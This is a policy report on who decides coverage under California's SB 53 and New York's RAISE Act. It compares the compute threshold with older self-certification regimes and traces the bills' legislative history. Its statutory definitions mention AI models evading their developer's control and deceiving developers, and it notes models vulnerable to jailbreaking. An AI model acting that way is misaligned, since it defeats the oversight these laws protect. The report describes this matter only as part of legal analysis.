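# Who decides that a frontier AI law applies: self-determined coverage and published safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

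## What the two laws require and who decides whether they apply

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws about the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Both require these companies to publish documents about their models and to report serious incidents to a state office. Companies that are big enough must also publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. These larger companies write their own safety plans, which the law then requires them to follow, and neither law sets a technical standard that models have to meet. Each company, rather than a public authority, also makes the first decision on whether the law applies to it, an arrangement called self-determined coverage.

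Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed those amendments, which replaced the whole text of the act, on March 27, 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 only California's duties are binding. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

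### Frontier models and the compute line

Both laws use the term "foundation model" for an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This includes the models behind general chatbots, but not a program that only predicts which film a subscriber will watch next. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The count includes later rounds of training.

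A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days. Only an organization with a great deal of money or hardware can do that much computation.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use the number of operations in its training as a proxy. The reasoning appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that legislators had in the final week. Progress in AI has come mostly from "scaling", meaning more resources for training, so the most advanced models at any moment tend to be those trained with the most computation.

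A second advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and often does so for its own budget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and on which SB 53 draws, compares several other measures a threshold could use: the developer's size, the model's cost, its test results and its number of users. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public come later still. A company that knows early that the law will cover it has time to prepare, and a law can hardly require precautions during training if nobody can tell until afterwards whom it covers.

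Training compute is a rough stand-in for risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models at the time fell below 10^26 operations, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) than comparable American ones. More efficient methods could also put dangerous capabilities in models below that threshold. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers now get more capability from reinforcement learning, a later form of training, and from "test-time compute", the computation a model uses while it is answering. The two laws count reinforcement learning but not test-time compute, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026) no existing compute-threshold regime attaches a duty to test-time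 compute. That paper still finds training compute useful as a first screen for models that may be highly capable. This is about as much as a law of this type needs from it, provided someone revisits the threshold.

### Two tiers of developer

A frontier developer is a person, usually a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. A company that only licenses, hosts or builds products on someone else's model is outside the definition, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most businesses that use AI therefore have no obligations under either law.

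A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Large frontier developers have heavier duties because they have the resources to meet them.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
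| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, basic facts | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Publish, follow and yearly review a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
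| Make no such statement about compliance with its own framework | No | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (California only) | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and share the cost of oversight (New York only) | No | Yes |

The frontier AI framework is the main document, in which a large frontier developer explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds and how it protects the models from theft. Singer and Phillips-Robins stress that SB 53 lets the company choose its methods and then requires it to follow them. The transparency report is shorter and covers a particular model. For a developer in the lower tier, it contains little more than the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions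 on use and a way to contact the developer.

The tiers also differ in enforcement. In both states, the section on civil penalties for these duties applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, below the $500 million threshold, breaks the law if it skips its transparency report, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under that section.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

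The documents have to deal with one class of danger, and the definition is the same in both states. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing or using it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

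- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

An incident must meet both parts of the definition, scale and kind. If a model gave bad medical advice and 60 patients died of it, the incident would be large enough but not of a listed kind. If a model autonomously stole $10 million, the incident would be of a listed kind but too small. Some summaries, including Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, obscure this by listing the casualty figure and the kinds of incident as if any one of them were enough.

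The term also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software when the model itself did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a market crash after an AI accident would not by itself meet the $1 billion threshold. The exclusion for public information fits a principle the Assembly committee took from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that policy should focus on what foundation models add to existing dangers. The committee wrote that a search engine can lead someone to the name of a pathogen, while a frontier model can guide that person through making one.

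Both states define a critical safety incident as a death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts); harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception. In California, a frontier developer of either tier has 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and in New York it will have 72 hours. Where lives are in imminent danger, both laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

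The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a covered developer must write about, but not who is covered. A company whose model passes 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if the model is harmless, and a company with a dangerous model below that threshold is not.

### The state bodies

Five offices have a role, three of them in California. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. From 2027 it must also publish anonymized incident figures each year. The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and advises the legislature on changes, but cannot make them itself. Only the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and that office also receives reports from whistleblowers.

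New York gives most of the administrative work to a new, unnamed office in its Department of Financial Services, which has been known mainly as a regulator of banks and insurers. The office will collect the incident reports and summaries and can write rules to implement the act. In California, by contrast, no agency has a general power to make rules under SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

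### How a company decides that it is covered

None of the three Californian offices designates developers as covered. The text of SB 53, reproduced in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, provides for no register, notice of coverage or certificate of exemption. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, roughly as follows.

1. Before a training run, engineers estimate how many operations it will take, including any later training they plan.
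2. If the total exceeds 10^26 and the model is a foundation model, the company becomes a frontier developer when the run begins.
3. The finance department adds up the gross revenues of the company and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. Above $500 million, the company is a large frontier developer.
4. Lawyers read off the duties for that tier, and the company starts to carry them out.

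The company does not have to consult the state at any step or report its conclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine advises its clients to carry out an "applicability assessment" along these lines for New York, and the assessment is in effect a private memo that no official has to see.

The first public sign of coverage is normally a document on the company's website, which for a large frontier developer is the framework. A framework is an uncertain sign because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in the act's findings. The act also does not require a framework to state that the developer is covered or how much compute its models took. The Office of Emergency Services can learn more from the summaries it receives, but these are exempt from California's public records law.

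A developer in the lower tier may go a long time without any public sign that the law covers it. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, let only its own staff use it, and not have to publish anything.

A company that decides the law does not cover it does nothing, and outsiders cannot tell from its silence whether the decision was right, careless or dishonest. Whether a company meets the law's definitions depends on facts, so the attorney general can bring a case arguing that the company was wrong, but someone must first suspect the error.

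New York adds a requirement that every large frontier developer file a disclosure statement with the New York office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Under the act's text, each developer still judges for itself whether it has to file (New York State Senate, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and lets regulators directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives regulators this power.

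California's approach follows from a wider theory of how to regulate a technology that its makers understand better than the state does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. According to the report, California still has to decide which companies should be subject to SB 53 as it implements the law. For now, the state trusts companies to determine whether they are covered, with little public checking.

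The legislature evidently saw the difficulty, because it requires the Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider how early a company can tell whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer. A training compute threshold lets a company tell early, but the result is hard for others to verify because the company that paid for the training run holds the records. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect.

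## Before AI: four laws that let companies decide whether they are covered

Lawmakers let companies and individuals decide whether a law covered them long before frontier AI existed. In the United States, people who work for foreign governments have done so since 1938 and food manufacturers since 1958. Companies that receive personal data from Europe have certified themselves since 2000, and since 2023 large businesses in California have had to work out whether two climate disclosure laws apply to them. Federal auditors have examined the rules on foreign agents and on food, and a private researcher checked the data-transfer scheme, so there is some evidence on how often people decide wrongly and how anyone discovers the mistake.

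### Foreign agents, from 1938

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers people who do political or public relations work in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government, political party or other foreign client. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work and report every six months on what they did and what the client paid. Congress passed the act after a committee found that Nazi Germany had built a propaganda network of American firms and citizens.

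Agents decide for themselves whether they have to register. They tell the department nothing if they conclude that they do not, either because no foreign client controls the work or because an exemption applies. The exemptions are broad and include purely commercial activity, scholarship and legal representation in court. Anyone in doubt can ask the department for an advisory opinion, but few do.

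The Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016) tested how well this worked. The auditors chose 78 of the 360 registrants active at the end of 2014, by risk rather than at random, and checked their filings from 2013 onward. Half had filed at least one six-monthly statement late, and eight had filed none in that period. The registrants reported 49 of their 86 new contracts late, by an average of 57 days.

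The audit's best-known figure, that 62 percent of initial registrations were late, is based on only 13 cases. Eight people registered 7 to 343 days late, three registered on time, and the other two had only verbal agreements with no recorded date. The Justice Department replied that more than half of the late filings arrived within 30 days of the deadline, according to Salon (2016).

All these numbers cover only people who registered. The auditors could not count those who wrongly failed to, and acknowledged that the department has no easy way to learn independently that someone should register. The closest thing to a measure comes from the small unit that runs the register. Over ten years, its staff searched news, websites and other public filings for likely agents and sent only about 130 letters of inquiry. Thirty-eight recipients, nearly three in ten, turned out to be required to register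 and then did so. That is a high share, but the unit wrote only where it already had some reason for suspicion.

Since 1995, lobbyists for foreign companies have been exempt from FARA if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which Congress administers. Filings under that act were one of the FARA unit's better sources, and its staff read them about once a month for signs that a foreign government was directing the lobbying. The staff could write to people but could not compel them to answer. The Justice Department asked Congress for the power to demand records in 1991 and again in 1999, but did not get it either time.

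A willful failure to register can bring a fine and up to five years in prison, but the department brought only seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial and two in guilty pleas to FARA charges. The department had not asked a court for an injunction since 1991. Its officials told the auditors that the law was meant to bring about disclosure, and that fining people for lateness might discourage them from coming forward. FBI agents complained that this reluctance wasted a useful deterrent.

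The prosecution of Paul Manafort soon provided a rough test of the agents' view. Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged Manafort, a former chairman of Donald Trump's campaign, over unregistered work for Ukraine, and Manafort pleaded guilty in 2018 to a conspiracy that included FARA violations. New registrations rose in those years. Publicity may have contributed as much to the increase as fear of prison, since many lobbyists had probably never given the act much thought.

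Enforcement has since become harder. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the government could not sue to make the casino owner Steve Wynn register after his alleged work for China had ended. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, and the FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. An agent who doesn't register before the work ends now faces little risk of being sued or prosecuted.

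FARA is an imperfect guide to AI because it depends on control by a foreign client, a relationship that both sides may want to hide and that leaves little physical trace. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, while almost anyone can act as a foreign agent, so there are far fewer candidates to check under a frontier AI law.

### Food ingredients, from 1958

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a food additive before anyone sells food that contains it. In 1958 Congress excluded from the definition of "food additive" any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. Legislators had in mind familiar ingredients such as vinegar and spices. When a company concludes that its ingredient is GRAS, it also concludes that the approval requirement does not apply.

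For some decades the FDA checked many of these conclusions. A company could ask the agency to affirm one, and the agency would review the evidence, take public comments and publish a rule. In 1997 the FDA proposed replacing this slow procedure with a voluntary notice. A company that sends a notice may receive a letter saying the FDA has no questions. But a company can choose not to notify the FDA, and one that does can keep selling the ingredient even if the FDA replies that the evidence is inadequate.

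The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010). GAO analyzed the FDA's database of notices from 1998 to 2008 and interviewed officials, companies, consumer groups and foreign regulators. Companies had sent 274 notices in that time, about 25 a year. The FDA had no questions about 77 percent of them, found 6 percent inadequate, and stopped reviewing 15 percent at the company's request. The rest were still pending.

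FDA officials could not estimate how many GRAS conclusions companies had reached without telling the agency. One international food company told the auditors that it made about five a year. The FDA keeps a database called Everything Added to Food in the United States, but the agency admits it is incomplete. Officials were not greatly worried because they believed GRAS substances generally pose little risk.

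The auditors also found that many companies reach their conclusions by convening a panel of experts, who may be company employees or paid consultants. The FDA has conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisers but had issued none for these panels, and it did not ask companies whether their experts were independent.

Wrong answers are hard to discover under such a system. Food contains many ingredients, so doctors who see a cluster of illnesses can rarely trace it to one of them, especially one the FDA has never heard of. In 2022, several hundred people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from Daily Harvest, and suspicion fell on tara flour, a protein ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA took until 2024 to announce that tara flour did not meet the GRAS standard and was an unapproved additive. Food containing an unapproved additive is legally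 adulterated, so the FDA can act against it, but the law sets no penalty for failing to notify the agency, because notice is voluntary.

GAO recommended in 2010 that the FDA require companies to send it basic information about every GRAS conclusion. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the agency had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the number of substances in use based on companies' own conclusions was still unknown in 2026, and cites a 2011 estimate of about 1,000.

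On August 10, 2026, the federal health department, HHS, announced a proposed rule that would make the notices mandatory, with comments open until December 9. A company would still judge its own ingredient, but it would have to tell the FDA that it had done so and, for a new ingredient, send its evidence. The FDA would add the notices to its public inventory. Officials stressed at an October webinar that the exemption from approval would remain (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

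Companies would have one year to send a short filing, without safety data, for ingredients already on the market, according to *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The sanction it describes for not filing is mild: the FDA would take a missing notice into account when choosing which substances to review. Companies would have to comply about 20 months after the agency publishes a final rule. The FDA's caution partly reflects doubts about its legal power to require notices at all. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new additive list isn't a ban — and won't be checked*, reported that the agency's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said mandatory reviews would need an act of Congress.

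Brian Ronholm and Michael Hansen of Consumer Reports object that the demand for safety data would not cover ingredients people already eat. In *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026), they also doubt that the FDA has enough staff to handle the extra notices. Susan Mayne, former head of the FDA's food program, told Perrone that the proposal was a reasonable first step toward a fuller inventory, although most of the ingredients on it would still not be reviewed. Both points seem right. An agency that doesn't know how many ingredients it has missed is poorly placed to choose which ones to examine, so the inventory is worth having even before anyone has time to read all of it.

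New York's legislature passed a bill, unanimously in the Senate, that would have made companies report the GRAS ingredients they had not disclosed to the FDA, along with the scientific basis for calling them safe. Governor Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026, eight months after she signed the RAISE Act amendments that set up a public list of large frontier developers. The Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026) quotes her objections that food ingredients were a federal matter, that the federal government was already acting, and that the bill would cost the state millions of dollars that were not in its budget. The RAISE Act avoids the budget problem by charging developers for its administration.

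A GRAS conclusion is a judgment about scientific opinion, so honest experts can disagree. Whether a training run passed 10^26 operations is mostly arithmetic, which leaves an AI developer less room for honest disagreement. But training compute is harder for outsiders to check, because nobody can determine it with any precision by examining a finished model, whereas a laboratory can buy a packet of food and test what is in it.

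### Personal data from Europe, from 2000

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the European Commission did not regard American law in general as adequate. In 2000, the two sides agreed on a scheme called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive European data if it publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles and certified this each year to the US Department of Commerce, which kept a public list of participants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, could then treat a broken promise as deception.

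Joining was voluntary. A company that stayed out had nothing to file but needed another legal basis for its transfers. Companies were therefore tempted to claim membership without meeting the requirements, whereas under an AI law they are tempted to claim they are not covered.

Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, tested the claims in 2008 by comparing the Commerce Department's list with companies' own websites and privacy policies. The list had 1,597 entries, of which 1,109 remained after Connolly removed duplicates and organizations that were no longer current. Only 348 of those offered people an affordable, independent way to resolve disputes, a basic requirement of the scheme. Another 206 organizations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Connolly needed no special access because both the list and the claims were public.

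The FTC brought its first cases in 2009, nine years after the scheme began, including cases against six companies that still advertised certifications they had let lapse. In January 2014 it settled with twelve more companies, among them the file-sharing company BitTorrent and three professional football teams. None of the twelve paid a fine, but they agreed not to misrepresent their membership of such schemes again and would face civil penalties if they did.

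The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance, and struck down its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020 for similar reasons. The current version, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and also relies on annual self-certification. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the challenge, appealed. Under the later schemes, the Commerce Department took on more of the checking itself, including looking for false claims. It also publishes the names of organizations that have dropped off the list, so outsiders can tell a company that has left from one that never joined.

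### California's climate disclosure laws, from 2023

California's two climate disclosure laws most closely resemble SB 53. Newsom signed both in October 2023. Senate Bill 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Senate Bill 261 requires those above $500 million, the threshold SB 53 later used, to report their financial risks from climate change. Neither statute requires a company that concludes it is below the threshold to say so.

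Neither statute defined "revenue" or "doing business in California." The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, had the power to make rules and had to define both terms. CARB's staff proposed using the state tax code's definition of gross receipts and taking the lower figure from a company's two previous years, so that one unusually good year would not bring the company under the law. Companies already calculate gross receipts for their tax returns, so this definition saves them work and gives the state a figure to compare with their answers.

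In September 2025, CARB also published a preliminary list of thousands of companies that it believed the laws covered, drawn from business records. No office has done this under SB 53. The staff warned that the list was incomplete and contained mistakes, and that a company missing from it might still have to report. Each company remained responsible for deciding whether it was covered, but a listed company had a reason to check and could expect to be asked why if it then filed nothing.

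The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year under the emissions law and $50,000 under the financial risk law. CARB set August 10, 2026, as the first deadline for emissions reports. It said in advance that it would not penalize companies for incomplete emissions data in the first year if they had made a good-faith effort. In November 2025, a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of the financial risk law while business groups pursued a First Amendment challenge.

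CARB could build its list because commercial databases estimate the revenue of most large companies. No comparable source covers training compute, so the same method would help with only the revenue half of the AI test. A state looking for frontier developers would also have far fewer companies to consider, perhaps a few dozen worldwide compared with CARB's thousands.

### What went with better compliance

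In each regime the company or agent decides first. They differ in what happens afterwards.

| Regime | Filing if the answer is "not covered" | Who can check | How wrong answers came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agents | None, though some exempt lobbyists file with Congress | Justice Department, with no power to demand records | Staff searches, letters of inquiry, criminal investigations | Up to five years in prison; seven criminal cases in 50 years |
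| Food ingredients | None at present; the FDA proposes to require a notice | FDA, if it knows the ingredient exists | Illness, petitions, new research | Food becomes adulterated; none for silence |
| Data transfers | None; membership is voluntary | Commerce Department, FTC and the public | Comparison of the public list with websites | Usually an order not to repeat the claim |
| Climate disclosure | None | CARB, using tax and business data | CARB can compare reports with its own list | Up to $500,000 a year for emissions, $50,000 for financial risk |

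No study compares these laws directly, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute their results to a single feature. Some patterns are still worth taking seriously.

A public register helped most where companies wanted to be on it. Connolly could expose false claims of Safe Harbor membership in a desk study by checking the list. Companies also volunteer for the FDA's inventory, because food manufacturers prefer to buy ingredients with a "no questions" letter. A register does much less to reveal someone who wants to stay off it. FARA has a searchable public register, but the FARA unit still had to read the news to find agents who had not registered.

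Outside data filled some of that gap. The FARA unit used lobbying filings made for another purpose, and CARB used revenue figures that it did not have to request from each company. Such records are useful because a company that wants to avoid one law will usually still comply with the other, and would have to falsify its records under both to conceal that it is covered.

FARA's record suggests that penalties matter when people expect them to be enforced. The statute allowed five-year prison sentences throughout the decades of low enforcement, and registrations rose once prosecutors brought a prominent case. The FTC's early Safe Harbor orders carried no fine, and Connolly was still finding hundreds of false claims in 2013, four years after the first order.

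None of the four regimes has had a rule in force that requires companies to report when they conclude they are not covered. The FDA's proposal would be the first real test of one. A GRAS notice states that the approval requirement does not apply and gives the company's reasons, so an agency that receives these notices can count them and pick some to check. An AI law could similarly require a short filing from any company that trains a model near 10^26 operations and concludes that it is not a frontier developer. This would impose little burden overall, because few companies come close to that level. But the state would still have to decide how close to 10^26 operations a model must be to require a filing, and a dishonest company could misstate that figure too.

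## 2023 to September 2025: how California came to leave the decision to developers

For a little under fifteen months, the US government required AI developers to report their largest training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the figure that California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they secured their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for reasons of national defense.

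Each company still worked out for itself whether a model passed 10^26. But the order required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster, meaning tens of thousands of chips wired together, to report its location and computing power to the department. An official with both sets of reports could have identified a company that had enough machines to train a frontier model but had not reported training one.

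In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter. Companies would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large computing cluster, that they had or planned within six months, and then answer the bureau's questions. A company that had reported once would also have had to confirm in later quarters if it had nothing new to report. This came close to requiring companies to declare that they were not covered, but it applied only to companies that had already reported.

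The bureau never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then California's legislature had passed a bill with the same compute threshold, and Governor Newsom had vetoed it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 53 and its failed predecessor, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer itself would have estimated the cost, using average cloud computing prices at the start of training.

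The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the compute test no longer mattered in practice, because a model had to pass both tests. The same money buys more computing each year. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million in a year, a company could then use almost twice as many operations without being covered. The bill would also have raised the dollar threshold with inflation from 2026.

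The earlier bill's duties were much heavier than those in SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before starting to train it. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set standards for auditors and updated the scope of the law by regulation. Developers would have hired outside auditors to check their compliance. The public and the attorney general would have received redacted copies of the resulting records, and the attorney general could have asked for the full versions.

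Most of these measures would have done little to expose developers that wrongly treated themselves as not covered. Auditors would have examined only the companies that hired them, and the attorney general could not have requested the full version of a document that a developer had never written. The board could have clarified the definition, but the committee's summary lists no power to search for developers that had misapplied it. Audits and records would have helped mainly with developers that disclosed one covered model but not another.

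The duty on computing clusters had more promise. Companies that run clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model on them, with penalties starting at $50,000 for violations. An attorney general who doubted a start-up's account could then have gone to its cloud provider, which would have made its own assessment. This would have given California an outside source, as lobbying filings did for the foreign agents unit. But it would not have helped with developers that train in their own data centers, as Google and Meta do, because the operator and the developer are the same company. For those developers, the most likely source was an employee, and the bill protected employees who reported noncompliance to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner.

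Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it put strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and could change as those capabilities did.

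Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California should not act alone. In the passages the committee quotes, he does not object to who decides whether a developer is covered. His criticism of size thresholds is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses thresholds based on training compute and company revenue.

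### The working group's three tests for a threshold

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked three experts to advise him on guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. The report took no position on any bill.

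The group advised legislators to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. If they want to spare start-ups, a company's revenue or headcount is a sensible measure. If they want to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, they should look at how a model performs on tests of those capabilities. The group then set out three practical considerations for any measure:

- **Determination time** is the earliest point at which anyone can know the figure, which favors compute over test results or user numbers.
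- **Measurability** is how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on a method. Without agreement, carrying out the law may stall while the parties argue over the specifics.
- **External verifiability** is whether anyone outside the company can measure it. Outsiders can repeat a risk test. To check training compute they may need to monitor the machines a developer uses, and they may have no way at all to observe the size of its training data.

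To support its point about verifiability, the group cited a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues of a New York City law on software that screens job applicants. Employers who use such software must publish a bias audit if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges whether it does. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. They called this "null compliance", because outsiders could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or had decided that it did not apply to them.

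This is the closest thing to a direct test of self-determined coverage in an AI law, and the result was poor. The comparison with SB 53 isn't exact, because whether software "substantially assists" a decision is, like a GRAS conclusion, more a matter of opinion than a count of operations. But a company's silence is just as hard to interpret under SB 53.

The group concluded that legislators should not rely on compute alone, and that if they used it at all, it might work best as an inexpensive first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. It saw one strength of compute in the fact that people who run or monitor computing facilities may be able to verify it. But this helps only if someone has a duty to check. SB 1047 would have given cluster operators part of that duty, but no version of SB 53 did.

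The group was also wary of thresholds based on company size. It said they could miss small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek, and cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Whatever threshold legislators chose, the group wanted a way to change both the measure and the number.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the working group reported, he added the duties to publish safety documents and report incidents. In a July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said these duties would turn the voluntary commitments of leading developers into law, so that all of them would compete on equal terms. He also stressed that the duties would apply to only a few well-resourced companies.

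The provisions on coverage changed twice in the next two months.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 on July 8 | SB 53 after the July 16 committee hearing | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Money test | Training cost over $100 million | None | Developer's revenue over $100 million | Revenue of developer and affiliates over $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
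| Who can change the scope | New state board | Attorney general, from 2027 | Attorney general, from 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yearly, from 2030 | No |
| Cluster operators assess customers | Yes | No | No | No |

The $100 million revenue threshold came from the Assembly's privacy committee, whose July analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that it would spare smaller start-ups the burden. The AI developer Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal. The committee offered the threshold in response to the working group's doubts about relying on compute alone. This was odd, because the group had doubted that compute was a good guide to risk, and a company's revenue is a worse one. The threshold made more sense as a way to protect start-ups, which the group had also said.

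The September 5 amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created a lower tier of basic duties for frontier developers below it. A company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would have had every duty under the July version, but now had only the basic ones. A company with the same model and $50 million in revenue had not been covered, but now had the basic duties. The amendments therefore covered more developers but required fewer to publish a framework.

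The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, still objected. They wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk, and they quoted the working group's warning about company size and its example of DeepSeek. They said in their letter that the bill covered only developers above $500 million, overlooking the new lower tier. In July, another trade group, Chamber of Progress, had attacked a $100 million compute-cost test that the bill did not contain. Anthropic, which supported the bill, agreed with exempting smaller companies because it thought they were less likely to build powerful models.

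The trade groups had a point about risk, but a risk test would still have left developers to decide first whether the law applied to them. It would also have given them more room for judgment than a count of operations does.

In July, the committee had added yearly audits by an independent firm, which would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. The committee compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams, but it delayed their start until 2030 because few qualified AI auditors existed. The September amendments removed the audits. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described enforcement as now more "trust" than "verify" and said that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company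 speaking up.

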